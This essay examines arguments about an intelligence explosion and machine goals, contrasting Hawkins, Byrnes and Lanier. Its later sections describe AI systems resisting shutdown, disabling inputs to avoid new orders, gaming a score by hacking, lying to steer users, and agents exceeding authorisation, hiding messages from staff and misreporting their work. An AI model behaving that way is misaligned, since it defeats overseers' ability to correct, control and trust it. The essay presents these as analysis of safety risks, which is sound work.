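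The requirement to learn continuously has the strongest independent support, because a system that cannot retain what it learns while in use is limited however it represents the world. The case for reference frames is harder to settle. If a network trained on text and images forms an internal map of how things are arranged, it has what Hawkins asks for, even though nobody designed it in. If it only learns associations that usually give the right answer, he is right, and the system should fail in situations those associations don't cover. Networks have become far more capable since 2021 without adopting his design, which weakens the claim that they needed it for the tasks they can now do.

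### His own forecasts

Hawkins has been too optimistic about his own programme. In 2014 he said the work would be finished in under five years. By 2020 he guessed it would take up to another twenty, although he also thought he and his colleagues were most of the way there. The paper they revised in August 2026 still has no detailed account of how the thalamus would compare the angles of a logo and a cup, and offers only a best guess about how the brain handles their relative size. No one has yet run software tests of its proposals about objects made of other objects.

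Hawkins's missed date is a reason to discount his confidence that the remaining problems are small. It does not refute his theory of the brain, just as the failure of Good's hope for an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 did not refute the feedback loop. Hawkins's later guess, twenty years from 2020, also puts him closer to the forecasters than his criticism of them suggests, since 2040 is only five years before Kurzweil's date for the merging of people and computers. Hawkins expects machines that learn as the neocortex does, perhaps within his readers' lifetimes. He expects some of them to think faster than people and have senses that people lack, but he does not expect a runaway increase in their intelligence.

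## Hawkins's argument that machine intelligence will not run away

Hawkins agrees with much of what singularity forecasters predict. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* printed short statements by scientists and business people under the heading "Tech Luminaries Address Singularity". In his, Hawkins wrote that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves and that "this might happen quickly". He expected these machines to be creative and to communicate in language, and some to be self-aware. These views are consistent with what Vinge wrote in the same issue, that the best answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as people is probably "Yes, but only briefly".

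They disagree about what happens afterwards. Hawkins took the singularity to mean that intelligent machines design other intelligent machines so that intelligence increases exponentially over a short period, and he wrote that this "will never happen". This denial is stronger than he needed, because it rules out the steady exponential growth of the r = 1 case as well as an explosion. He returned to the subject in "The Terminator Is Not Coming", a 2015 essay for the technology site Recode, and again in chapter 11 of *A Thousand Brains*. Together, the three texts contain four arguments of uneven strength.

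### Knowledge has to be learned

The best of the four arguments follows from Hawkins's definition of intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. "Intelligence is largely defined by experience and training," he wrote in 2008, and only partly by brain size and algorithms. A good algorithm allows a machine to learn, but the machine starts out knowing almost nothing. If an intelligent machine designed a better one, the new machine would be like a gifted infant, and somebody would still have to train it in every field where it was meant to excel.

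Training takes time partly because, in Hawkins's theory, people learn by moving, for instance by walking through a new house. In *Jeff Hawkins* (2021), an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he added that the brain uses prediction to find out where its model is wrong. If a water bottle feels hot instead of cold as expected, or the cap turns the wrong way, the surprise shows which part of the model needs correcting. This is a reason to doubt that thinking harder can replace experience. If a mind's model is mistaken, many of the conclusions it draws from that model will be too, and the mind will not discover this without checking them against something outside itself.

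On a podcast from Numenta, Hawkins gave the example of people who believe the earth is flat. Shown facts that don't fit, they try to squeeze them into their model, because the alternative is to throw it away and start again. There is presumably nothing wrong with their neocortex. (The AI researcher François Chollet makes a related argument, that a mind's environment limits its intelligence.)

Hawkins probably underrates design, though. In the twentieth century, several psychologists raised chimpanzees in their own homes, and the animals never learned to talk, despite having much the same experience as a human child. *New report*, Yudkowsky's outline of a 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, gives two possible explanations for the gap between the species. Humans may be smarter as individuals, or their ancestors may have made a single leap by becoming able to accumulate knowledge. The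 second explanation is closer to Hawkins's view, since it attributes modern engineering mostly to what people have learned from one another. But it also implies that a change in the brain made that learning possible.

A better design can also reduce the amount of experience a learner needs, which shortens the training time that Hawkins treats as a limit on better designs. A machine that learns a field from a tenth of the examples trains in roughly a tenth of the time. Current language models have plenty of room for improvement here, since they train on far more text than any child hears.

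### One year of training, 10,000 copies

The strongest objection to the argument from experience is that what software has learned, unlike a person's knowledge, can be copied directly.

Suppose a machine takes a year to learn to diagnose faults in gas turbines. Its owner then copies everything it has learned onto 10,000 machines of the same design, which takes perhaps a day. Training 10,000 human engineers to the same standard would take a total of 10,000 years of study. Over the next year, the copies do 10,000 years' worth of work. If one kind of fault turns up only once in 10,000 years of work, a human engineer would almost certainly never see it, but the copies will probably see it about once a year. When one of them has found the cause, the owner can give the answer to all the rest.

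In the Recode essay, Hawkins accepted that intelligent machines could skip training by copying. *The Future of Intelligence*, a set of university lecture notes on the last chapter of *On Intelligence*, also lists "replicability" among the advantages he saw in such machines, along with speed, capacity and new kinds of senses. His argument in the essay was that to learn something nobody knows, a machine would still have to form hypotheses, run experiments and wait for the results.

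Suppose that turbine blades made of a new alloy crack after about 20 years in service, and that nobody knows this yet. Copying cannot spread this knowledge because no machine has it. The 10,000 machines could each watch one new blade for a year and accumulate 10,000 years of observation without seeing a crack. *New report* contrasts the returns from faster thought, in which each step depends on the one before, with the returns from more thought in parallel. Copies add thought in parallel, so they are much better at finding rare events than slow ones.

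Copying also works less well between generations of machines. A network with a new structure usually cannot load an old network's parameters, so a redesigned machine has to train again. The old machines can shorten this training by supplying worked examples and marking the new machine's attempts, since being taught is generally far quicker than finding things out. Each step of Good's loop still requires some training, but much less than the infant comparison suggests.

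Simulation shortens the process further. Monty learned its 77 household objects entirely in simulation. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours, starting with only the rules, by playing 44 million games against itself. Chess is unusually well suited to simulation because its rules define the game completely. A simulated turbine includes only the physics that engineers have put into it. It might still reveal the cracks if they follow from known physics in a way that nobody has worked out. Hawkins gave Fridman a similar example of architects using a model of a house to find out how it will look from a given spot or how far the garage is from the pool. But if the cracks come from a property of the alloy that nobody has measured, the simulation will not show them.

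### Harris on speed

The writer and podcaster Sam Harris (2021) questioned Hawkins about the dangers of AI in *The Future of Intelligence*, an episode released that July. According to Datadoodle's *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blogger's account of the conversation, Harris "pounded away" at the difference in speed. He argued that machines will think so much faster than people that even those in charge won't understand what is going on inside them, and that with so much complexity there must be countless ways to stumble into grave danger. Hawkins was not persuaded that this threatened human existence.

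In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins allows that a machine might run a million times faster than a brain, but argues that it could not acquire new knowledge a million times faster. At that speed, the machine would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, but it would still have to wait a full day for the result of a day-long experiment, which is enough time for some 2,700 years of thought.

This is correct, but it leaves out what the machine could do with the 2,700 years. It could learn more from the results it already had and choose its next experiments more carefully, so that it needed fewer of them. How far thought can replace experiment varies enormously between subjects. Mathematics needs no experiments, which may partly explain why OpenAI's model could produce 722 papers on open problems in 2026. A medical trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, however clever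 its designer.

AI research falls somewhere in between, and it matters most here because Good's loop requires a machine that can make discoveries about AI. The machine's experiments would mostly be training runs, which can take from minutes to months but go faster with more chips or more efficient software. Hawkins's examples, such as exploring a house, come from learning about the physical world, so they make the delay look more fixed than it is for AI research.

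His reply also addresses only half of what Harris said. Harris worried that people would be unable to follow the machine's thinking, which could happen even if the machine never learned a new fact about the world. This worry is closer to Vinge's sense of the singularity than to Good's, and a limit on the rate of discovery does not address it.

### A computer that designs computers

In his 2008 statement, Hawkins also argued that intelligent machines designing intelligent machines would be no different from a computer that can design computers faster than itself. Progress would speed up for a while, but there are limits to how big and how fast a computer can be, so the process would end where human designers would have ended anyway. "We'd just get there a bit faster," he wrote.

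Engineers have since built a modest version of this. Mind Matters (2021) quotes a *New Scientist* report that Google had used an AI to design faster processors, and had used the results in its next generation of computers for running the same type of AI. The reporter, Matthew Sparkes, thought the new chip could conceivably help design its successor. As Hawkins would have expected, this feedback loop did not lead to runaway improvement. However, the AI only arranged the components on the chip. People did most of the remaining design work, and a factory then had to make the chip, so the example is weak evidence of what would happen if machines did the whole job.

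The weak point of the analogy is the words "a bit". In the r = 2 case of the growth model, suppose that software can become at most about a thousand times better. If AI does the research, reaching that limit takes 40 months. If people do it at a steady rate, with the same 12 months for the first doubling, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last and the total is 75 years. Both end in the same place, as Hawkins said, but AI gets there more than 70 years sooner.

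It also matters how far the brain is from the physical limits of computing. In the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, John Horgan, a science writer sceptical of the singularity, roughly estimated that the brain performs 10 quadrillion operations a second. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so each operation uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The physical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, some 700,000 times less.

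This comparison is crude, since a connection between neurons may do much more than handle one bit. Horgan also cites the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspects that the brain computes at scales both above and below the single neuron, and that its total power may be many orders of magnitude greater than such estimates. If so, the margin could be far smaller. But a machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, so machines could exceed the human level even if computers never became more efficient than neurons. A physical limit certainly exists, but Hawkins gives no reason to think it is close to the human level, and his concession that machines will surpass people implies that it is not.

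### Matter, energy and time

Hawkins argues more generally that exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely because it "requires the exponential consumption of resources (matter, energy, and time)", and these always run out.

In the textbook example of exponential growth, a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would have descendants weighing more than the Earth in less than two days, but the bacteria run out of food first. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a student page at Stanford that draws on Hawkins, adds the examples of human population and oil production. Following the physicist Theodore Modis, it argues that growth that looks exponential is usually the first half of an S-shaped curve. It also cites Gordon Moore, who said in 2005 that his law could not hold indefinitely because of "the nature of exponentials".

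All of this is true of a population of bacteria, where growth just means more bacteria, but it applies less easily to a technology that improves. Felten's ten-billion-fold increase in computing capacity did not use ten billion times as much silicon or electricity, because engineers kept making transistors smaller. Better software needs even less, since it can run on existing chips. Hawkins's mention of time is odder still. Each doubling in steady exponential growth takes the same amount of time, so the time consumed does not grow exponentially. He may have meant working time, the hours of research that each improvement requires. Those hours can grow exponentially, but more machines or faster ones can supply them without taking more calendar time.

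The argument works much better against scaling, where each further cut in a model's error takes ten times as much computing power. Nobody can keep multiplying the world's data centres by ten, so progress in AI would have to slow down if it depended entirely on building more of them.

Hawkins has also distinguished intelligence from self-replication. steve.blog's *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) reports on a talk in which he said the danger lies in self-replication and denied that AI is inherently dangerous. A machine that cannot build or acquire more hardware can use only what people give it. The distinction is sensible but offers limited reassurance about resources, because companies that profit from intelligent machines have good reason to keep buying hardware for them.

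### Many machines, none of them godlike

Finally, Hawkins wrote that "There will be no single godlike intelligent machine." He argued that intelligent machines, like today's computers, would come in many shapes and sizes, for many different problems. He made a similar point about people in the Fridman interview. He and Fridman can each know a lot about things the other doesn't, so two people can both be very smart without there being a single scale on which to rank them.

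The Stanford page takes this to mean that intelligence consists of skill at narrowly defined technical tasks. Hawkins cannot have meant that, because his theory depends on a single, general method of learning. His machines would specialise because they had learned different things, just as a plumber and a lawyer have different skills but much the same neocortex. The prediction is therefore less secure than it looks, since a larger machine, or one that could take in what several others had learned, might have many specialities at once. A single language model can already write software, translate and prove theorems, which is a wider range of skills than Hawkins's comparison would suggest.

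Suppose he is right anyway, and every machine has a single speciality. One designs chips, another writes training programs, a third sets practice problems and a fourth looks for mistakes. None of them fits Good's description of a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task, so Good's argument fails as he worded it. But the loop still works if the machines' combined work leads to better versions of each of them. In the growth model, R is the total amount of research, however many machines contribute to it. Hawkins has described human achievement in a similar way, telling Fridman that people are "intelligent individuals" whose intelligence is much greater when they work together, because one can learn some physics and pass it on to another.

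Specialised machines could still leave gaps that limit how much AI research speeds up. If they can instantly do nine-tenths of the work, measured by the time it used to take people, the remaining tenth still takes people as long as before, so research as a whole goes at most ten times faster. If the machines can do 99 per cent of it, the limit is a hundred times. The limit depends on how much of the work the machines cover between them, and the number of machines or the absence of a godlike one is not much of a guide to that. The prediction does matter for who ends up with power, since a world of many competing machines is less likely to fall under the control of one.

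### Adding experiments to the loop

Hawkins's remarks about chips, matter and energy concern the ceiling at which S stops growing. They are compatible with any value of r, and with an explosion that ends far above human intelligence. His argument from experience concerns the speed of the loop, and it can be put directly into the growth model.

This example again uses r = 2, with a first doubling that lasts 12 months. Nine of those months are now work that speeds up as the AI improves, and the other three are spent waiting for experiments, which don't speed up. The table compares the original model with one version in which the wait is always three months and another in which each new doubling needs experiments 1.41 times as long as the last.

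| Doubling of S | No waiting | Three-month wait every time | Wait grows each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 9.4 months | 10.6 months |
| Tenth | 0.5 months | 3.4 months | 68 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 40 months | 60 months | 21 years |

A constant wait prevents the runaway in the strict sense. No doubling can take less than three months, so growth settles into an exponential and software quality never becomes infinite. But exponential growth with a doubling time of about three months is still what Hawkins said would never happen, and the thousandfold improvement arrives only 20 months later than it would without the wait.

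Hawkins is right only if the experiments keep getting longer. That often happens as a science matures. J. J. Thomson discovered the electron in 1897 with a glass tube on a laboratory bench, while finding the Higgs boson in 2012 took a circular collider 27 kilometres around. Hawkins doesn't show that AI research will go the same way. It will if the important discoveries about AI require the largest and slowest training runs. But if small, quick runs are usually a good guide to the results of large ones, a machine could learn most of what it needed without much waiting.

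## Whether an intelligent machine would have goals of its own

How fast machines overtake people would matter much less if the machines only did what people wanted. In 1965 Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who fear an intelligence explosion mostly doubt that it will be docile. They expect Good's loop to end in a machine that is far better than people at achieving its goals, and they worry that its makers will not have chosen those goals.

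In chapter 11 of *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins writes that people who fear intelligent machines will defy us have no understanding of what intelligence is. This argument doesn't depend on his claims about how fast machines can improve. If he is right, machines could improve as quickly as Good expected and still have no wish to defy anyone.

### A map does not want to go anywhere

Hawkins compares the model of the world in the neocortex to a map. A doctor or an invading army can use a map equally well to reach a village, but the map itself "will not desire to go someplace". Hawkins thinks the same is true of the neocortex, so a machine that copied only the neocortex would have no goals of its own, even if it knew how to do a great many things.

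Hawkins argues that people's desires come from older parts of the brain. Anatomists dispute his division between old and new, but his argument requires only that one part learns and another supplies the drives. He imagines a conversation between the old brain and the neocortex. The old brain is hungry. The neocortex reports two places where there was food in the past, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live, but has no preference between them. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that amount to an order not to cross the field.

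Hawkins accepts that some intelligent machines would need motivation. Robots sent to build a settlement on Mars, for example, might otherwise sit idle. But he expects designers to choose these drives deliberately and to add safety features, much as carmakers add a system that brakes for an obstacle even when the driver is pressing the accelerator. The blog Datadoodle quotes him telling Harris that an intelligent machine would be like a smart computer unless "we put some bad things in it". People could do that, he said, just as they could make bad cars, but they don't. The blogger doubted that good intentions would last. A simpler problem with the comparison is that carmakers regularly recall cars for defects that nobody put there on purpose.

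Hawkins also addresses what he calls the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine pursues a harmful goal and nobody can stop it. He says this requires two improbable things. The machine must accept its first order and ignore all later ones, and it must be able to commandeer enough of the world's communications, production and transport to defeat every human effort to stop it. He asks why anyone would design such a machine.

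Two unlikely things are more likely to happen together if one makes the other more likely. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that a machine would ignore later orders, and a one in 100 chance that it would gain the means to keep people from interrupting it. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be one in 10,000. But a machine determined to finish its first task has a reason to gather those means. If half of the machines that ignored later orders succeeded, the chance of both would be one in 200, which is fifty times higher. How many would succeed depends on how capable they are, and an intelligence explosion would increase their capability.

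### Somebody has to write the judge

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives the most useful reply to Hawkins because he agrees with him about so much else. Byrnes accepts that the neocortex runs a general learning method with some help from neighbouring structures, that building a machine on the same principles need not take centuries, and that goals are separate from intelligence. He published his review in 2021 and invited comments on Numenta's forum, in a thread called *My "Thousand Brains" book review*.

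In Hawkins's imagined conversation, one part of the brain proposes plans and another accepts or rejects them. Byrnes calls the second part the judge and asks what code should go in it. If the judge understood the world well enough to recognise a good Mars settlement, it would be an intelligent machine too and would need goals from somewhere. So he assumes the judge is a fairly simple program that people write by hand. Such a program can't recognise a good settlement and can only check something like the number of sealed buildings with breathable air, so it would accept a plan to build a thousand empty ones.

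Byrnes gives the example of a machine that runs a company. The shareholders' lawyers insist that its judge score only the share price, counting a higher price as good and a lower one as bad. The machine makes sound business decisions for a year or two, but it keeps learning and eventually works out that breaking into the stock exchange's computers and changing the number would raise the price more than any business decision could. The judge scores this as good because it measures only the listed price. Safety researchers call this outer misalignment, meaning that the goal people wrote down differs from the one they had in mind.

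A second problem arises even if the written goal is perfect. The settlement needs an oxygen machine, the oxygen machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and there isn't any. While the robot thinks about where to find some, its judge has to score the promising ideas highly, although it has no representation of lubricant. In Byrnes's solution, which he believes the brain also uses, the judge passes value backwards from the goal. It starts by valuing the settlement, assigns value to oxygen machines because a plan uses one to reach the settlement, and then does the same for gears and lubricant. The robot ends up with many learned values attached to patterns the judge can't interpret. Some of these values may drift away from the original goal, a problem called inner misalignment, as when a person who began saving money for old age ends up unable to bring themselves to spend it.

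Byrnes points out that Hawkins himself wants the values he has learned to override the drives evolution gave him. *A Thousand Brains* describes how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and Hawkins favours doing so. He doesn't explain why a machine with a copy of the same neocortex would keep following the drives that engineers gave it.

The judge could instead be a neural network that learns from examples of good and bad behaviour. Byrnes allows for this, but the difficulty then lies in the examples. A network trained on 5,000 of each kind will learn some rule that separates them, but it may not be the rule its trainers had in mind.

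### Fetching the coffee

Hawkins asked why anyone would build a machine that obeys its first order and ignores the rest. Byrnes applies an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell to this design and shows how someone could build such a machine by accident.

A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. On its way to the kitchen, it sees its owner coming and correctly predicts that she is about to ask for tea instead. Its model of the world produces two plans, and the judge scores each by how likely it is to achieve the goal. The percentages are illustrative.

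| Plan | What the robot predicts | Score if the goal is "fetch coffee" | Score if the goal is "carry out her latest order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep listening | She asks for tea and gets it | 2% | 95% |
| Switch off the microphone | It never hears her and brings coffee | 95% | 2% |

With the first goal, the robot switches off its microphone, though it has no fear of death and no urge to rebel. Nobody has changed its goal yet, so the judge still scores by that goal and gives a low score to the future in which the robot fetches tea, because that future has no coffee. The robot's map is working exactly as Hawkins says it should, and a better map would only help the robot foresee the new order sooner.

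A machine can rarely finish a task if someone switches it off, changes its goal or takes away its resources, so almost any goal gives it some reason to prevent these things. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and people usually credit it to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Greater intelligence also helps with most tasks, so a machine with an ambitious goal would have a reason to improve itself, as in Good's loop, even if nobody had asked it to.

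Byrnes agrees that nobody should give a robot such a single-minded goal, and the last column of the table shows that a better goal removes the problem with the microphone. But the judge must still measure whether the robot has carried out the latest order. If it counts completed orders, the robot can raise its score by steering its owner towards easy ones, perhaps by telling her that the kettle is broken so that she asks for water. If someone adds a rule against lying, the robot will search among the plans that remain.

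Hawkins's comparison with automatic brakes fails because a car never looks for a way around its own brakes, as an intelligent machine might. Hawkins regards self-copying as the real danger, and engineers could add a module to block it. But if copying would help the machine achieve its goal, the machine would try to plan around the module, and it is much cleverer than the module. Byrnes would install the module anyway, since it might prevent accidents while the machine is still learning. He expects it to keep working later only if the machine also wants it to.

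### What Hawkins could answer

Hawkins could suggest leaving the judge out, so that the machine only answers questions and people decide what to do with the answers. Byrnes was once keen on this idea but later lost confidence in it. He thinks a mind without rewards would be poor at choosing which approach to try on a hard problem and when to give it up. Hawkins's own theory also implies a need for goals, because it holds that an intelligent machine must learn by moving. Even if the model it builds needs no goals, something has to decide where the machine moves. Monty's designers, for example, gave it the small, harmless goal of moving its sensor to the spot that best distinguishes between its two leading hypotheses.

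A machine of this kind might still be safe. But it would be much less useful for an intelligence explosion, because Good's loop requires a machine that can carry on a programme of research. If people had to make all the choices, the loop could go no faster than they made them.

One reader on the Numenta forum dismissed Byrnes's review as "Fear, Uncertainty, Doubt" and told him to study the basal ganglia. The reader argued that judging happens in the basal ganglia, but that motivation really comes from the reward and punishment signals that feed into them. Hawkins could say the same, and add that engineers would design those signals. Byrnes would mostly agree with the anatomy, but it explains where a brain's motivation comes from, not which signals would make a robot want to build a good settlement on Mars.

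A better answer would be that engineers seldom get anything exactly right and seldom need to. They could build weak machines first, see what goes wrong and correct the signals before building stronger ones. Most people grow up with crude drives and still tolerate being interrupted when they act on them. The plan is reasonable as long as the mistakes appear while the machines are still weak enough to correct, so it depends on the loop being fairly slow. The comparison with people is less comforting than it seems, because people also have social instincts, which nobody knows how to write as code, and no single person is powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

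The dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can specify a motivation precisely enough that a very capable machine pursues what its makers meant. If they can, Hawkins is right that a machine will want only what people give it. If they can only approximate what they meant, a machine can resist its makers even though nobody designed it to. Byrnes has the stronger argument so far, because Hawkins treats designing motivations as routine but offers no method for doing it. Byrnes says the problem is unsolved and might have no solution, but unlike some who share his worries, he doesn't say disaster is certain.

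### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Today's language models provide some evidence, because their training has both parts that Byrnes describes. Learning to predict text gives them something that at least functions as a map. The reinforcement learning that follows provides a judge by scoring their attempts at tasks.

In 2025 the research group Palisade Research ran a test similar to Russell's coffee example. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, its researchers gave models simple problems and let them discover that their computer would shut down before they had finished. To finish the task, several leading models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed not to. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had examined an earlier version of the test and found that the models they tried stopped resisting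 once the instructions clearly put shutdown ahead of the task. Their result suggests that those models were pursuing a badly stated goal and had no desire to survive. This is only partly reassuring, because Russell's robot also resists shutdown without any desire to survive.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were likewise trying to do well on a test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. OpenAI said it had been closely monitoring only its "highest risk workloads". MacRumors (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude had done something similar and that a Meta model had hacked another company. Meta's model was taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so hacking was presumably part of its task, though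 hacking that company was not.

In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do more complex tasks without human help. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in the Milwaukee Sun article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model was less lazy than before but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users. According to the Wall Street Journal, tests also found more deception than in its predecessor, including cases where the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI has not explained the cause. Training the model to finish more of its tasks may also have rewarded it for exceeding its permissions and making unfinished work sound complete, which would be an ordinary case of outer misalignment.

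Companies do add safety features, as Hawkins expected. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on 3 September, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance at each step, if it has the right tools and access. OpenAI therefore strengthened its protections against the model's harmful cyber actions. Those protections have to hold against a system skilled at finding weaknesses, and Byrnes raised the same difficulty about the module that blocks copying.

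Hawkins could fairly object that none of these systems is only a model of the world. Their developers trained them to act and to complete tasks, so their pursuit of goals doesn't refute his claim that a model of the world has no goals of its own. He would add that they are not intelligent by his definition. But he also claims that designers would have to go out of their way to give a machine dangerous motivations, and the evidence counts against that. OpenAI deliberately gave GPT-6.1 Astra a motivation to do long tasks well, and the model also exceeded its authority and misreported its work, which nobody had wanted. The company caught this before release, as Hawkins would expect of competent engineers, but it had missed the message board for months.

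## Lanier's argument that artificial intelligence is a belief, not a thing

Hawkins and Byrnes disagree about what an intelligent machine would want. Jaron Lanier rejects the question because it treats a computer program as a person. In his view, there are only computers and the people who build them, use them and supply them with data, and "artificial intelligence" is a story that some of those people have come to believe.

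Lanier left the games company Atari in 1985 and co-founded VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual-reality goggles. He was later chief scientist of a firm that Google bought for its face-recognition work, and he has worked at Microsoft since 2006. He finds neural networks and theorem-proving programs fascinating and useful, but he objects to the mythology around them, and has done so in much the same terms since 2000.

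### Cybernetic totalism

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay for the discussion site Edge, described a creed that he found among many of his friends and colleagues. He called it cybernetic totalism, the belief that information and computation are the best and complete description of reality and of people. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had used "cybernetic" for a comparison between steering a ship and the feedback in a device such as a thermostat. Lanier admired the comparison, but not the people who had made it the only way of seeing anything. He listed six beliefs:

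1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are no more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or is an unimportant side effect.
4. Darwin's account of biology, or something like it, is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will soon overwhelm everything else on Earth, people included, perhaps in about 2020.

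The last of these is the singularity. Lanier added that being human after it would supposedly be either impossible or very different from anything we can now know, which is close to Vinge's version. The beliefs about Darwin and Moore's law are part of his separate argument about why software improves so slowly.

Lanier argued that the forecast depends on the belief that people are patterns, because someone has to write the first program clever enough to start Good's loop, and people had shown no sign of being able to. Believers therefore expect computers to become smart by themselves, which is plausible only if a computer could contain a mind.

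Lanier doubted this partly because he doubted that computers exist as computers in their own right. He wrote that Martians might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater. The voltages in a chip stand for numbers only because people have agreed to read them that way. This argument is reasonable for a computer sitting on a table, but Martians would notice a difference between a space heater and a Macintosh that was driving a car.

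Lanier had argued about experience for years with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In Lanier's account, Dennett would say that experience is an illusion that arises because one part of a machine has to model the rest. Lanier would answer that an illusion is an experience, so the explanation assumes what it was meant to explain away. He once suggested that the only humans who could be proved to lack inner experience were certain professional philosophers. Harvey Blume, writing about the manifesto in The American Prospect, quotes Dennett's reason for thinking that robots might become conscious, which is that people are conscious and "we are a sort of robot ourselves".

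Lanier wrote that the cataclysm seemed to follow inevitably from the way Dennett and the biologist Richard Dawkins describe the world, though he wondered whether they saw some flaw in the logic. Dennett evidently did, as his reply dismissed the hope of physical immortality through cell repair any time soon as a foolish technocratic fantasy, according to Du Pasquier (2002) in the mailing-list post *Re*. Kurzweil disagreed with Lanier from the other side. In his own reply, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he accepted that experience is real and important but kept his forecast. The six beliefs may often go together, but some people hold only some of them.

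### The Turing test in reverse

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. If the judge couldn't, Turing thought, people might as well grant that the machine thinks. Lanier describes Turing as making a stronger claim, that the machine would deserve the moral standing of a person.

Lanier's objection applies to either version of the Turing test. A machine can pass because it has become more like a person, or because the person has become less intelligent and less human, and the result looks the same. He thought people helped computers pass small Turing tests every day by putting up with stupid software.

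Lanier's example was the credit rating. He argued that Americans borrow money they don't need because the programs that rate them give better scores to people with a record of borrowing, and that they thereby make themselves stupid so the software can seem smart. Lenders kept trusting the ratings even as personal bankruptcies surged at a time of low unemployment and great prosperity.

Lanier's example of credit ratings shows people adapting to a system more than believing in a mind. Nobody thinks the rating program is a person. Borrowers adapt to it because lenders have the money, and they would do the same for a human clerk with the same rulebook. His example of Microsoft Word fits his argument better. Word had features that guessed what the user wanted to type, and almost everyone he asked hated them. Someone had designed those features in the belief that the program could know what people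 meant.

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) applied the same idea to recommendations. He thought Netflix's recommendation engine mostly distracted people from how few films the service then had to stream. He also argued that nobody could say whether such a system was measuring people's tastes or manipulating them.

Suppose a service has ten equally good films and puts one at the top of every screen. Most customers watch that one, the program records that it is popular, and it stays at the top. The viewing figures would look much the same if it were the best film. The company, unlike its customers, could test whether the recommendation made the film popular by withholding recommendations from a random tenth of customers and comparing what they watch. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because those customers would have spent years seeing other companies' recommendations, and Lanier's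 point was that no population remains untouched by them.

A comparison group can also help test whether judges in a Turing test have simply lowered their standards. If they have, old programs should fool them as well as new ones. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen made this comparison in 2025, with judges who talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to play a particular sort of person, judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. They took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23 per cent of the time. The judges could still tell a bad imitation from a person, so most of the change came from better programs.

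Lanier's explanation is more plausible where human approval is the only measure. If the people who rate a language model's answers like confident and agreeable ones, training will produce more of them, and the scores will rise whether or not the answers improve. In the growth model, S would look larger than it is. This doesn't apply when a computer checks a proof or runs a program's tests, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's politeness.

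### The circle of empathy

Lanier asked readers to imagine that each person draws a "circle of empathy" around themselves. Inside it are the things that deserve empathy, respect and rights, and that the person treats roughly as equals. Everything outside matters less. Very broadly, he wrote, liberals want to widen the circle and conservatives want to shrink it. He observed that most of his colleagues wanted to let computers in, at least eventually.

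Lanier left computers out of his "circle of empathy". He didn't think anyone could prove either way whether a computer could be sentient, and he compared attempts to prove that one could with the old proofs of God's existence. He argued that everyone has to draw the circle somewhere, and that where they draw it is ultimately a matter of faith. He gave practical, aesthetic and political reasons for his own choice but said it rested on faith too.

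Lanier also thought people would be very bad at recognising a superior mind. They could compare it only with themselves, and would judge it about as reliably as owners judge the characters of their dogs. He wrote that anyone who expects its arrival to be obvious should "visit a dog show" or a meeting of people who believe aliens have abducted them.

This is a fair warning about judging sentience, but bad judges can overlook a mind as easily as they can imagine one. Poor judgment is much less of a problem for assessing ability. For example, an owner may be quite wrong about what a dog feels and still be right that it found the ball.

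The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that Lanier was "a closet Searlean". The philosopher John Searle had imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word, and concluded that running a program can't amount to understanding. Kurzweil, who quotes Brooks in his Edge reply, complained that Searle and Lanier both assume their conclusion. He also asked whether Lanier would admit neurons to his circle of empathy, since computers can already imitate them in detail. Lanier had in effect conceded that he was assuming his conclusion when he said his choice rested on faith. The question about neurons is harder for him to answer, because he would have to explain why the material matters, and the manifesto doesn't.

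### A religion among engineers

In August 2010 Lanier wrote a New York Times opinion piece called "The First Church of Robotics". The passage from it in The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010) attributes the singularity's appeal to the fear of death. Lanier wrote that computer scientists are as terrified by the human condition as anyone and want a way of thinking that answers it. He called the result a new religion, "expressed through an engineering culture". The Hannah Arendt Center's *Jaron Lanier* (2010) highlights his other worry, that people who think of computers as people will come to think of people as computers.

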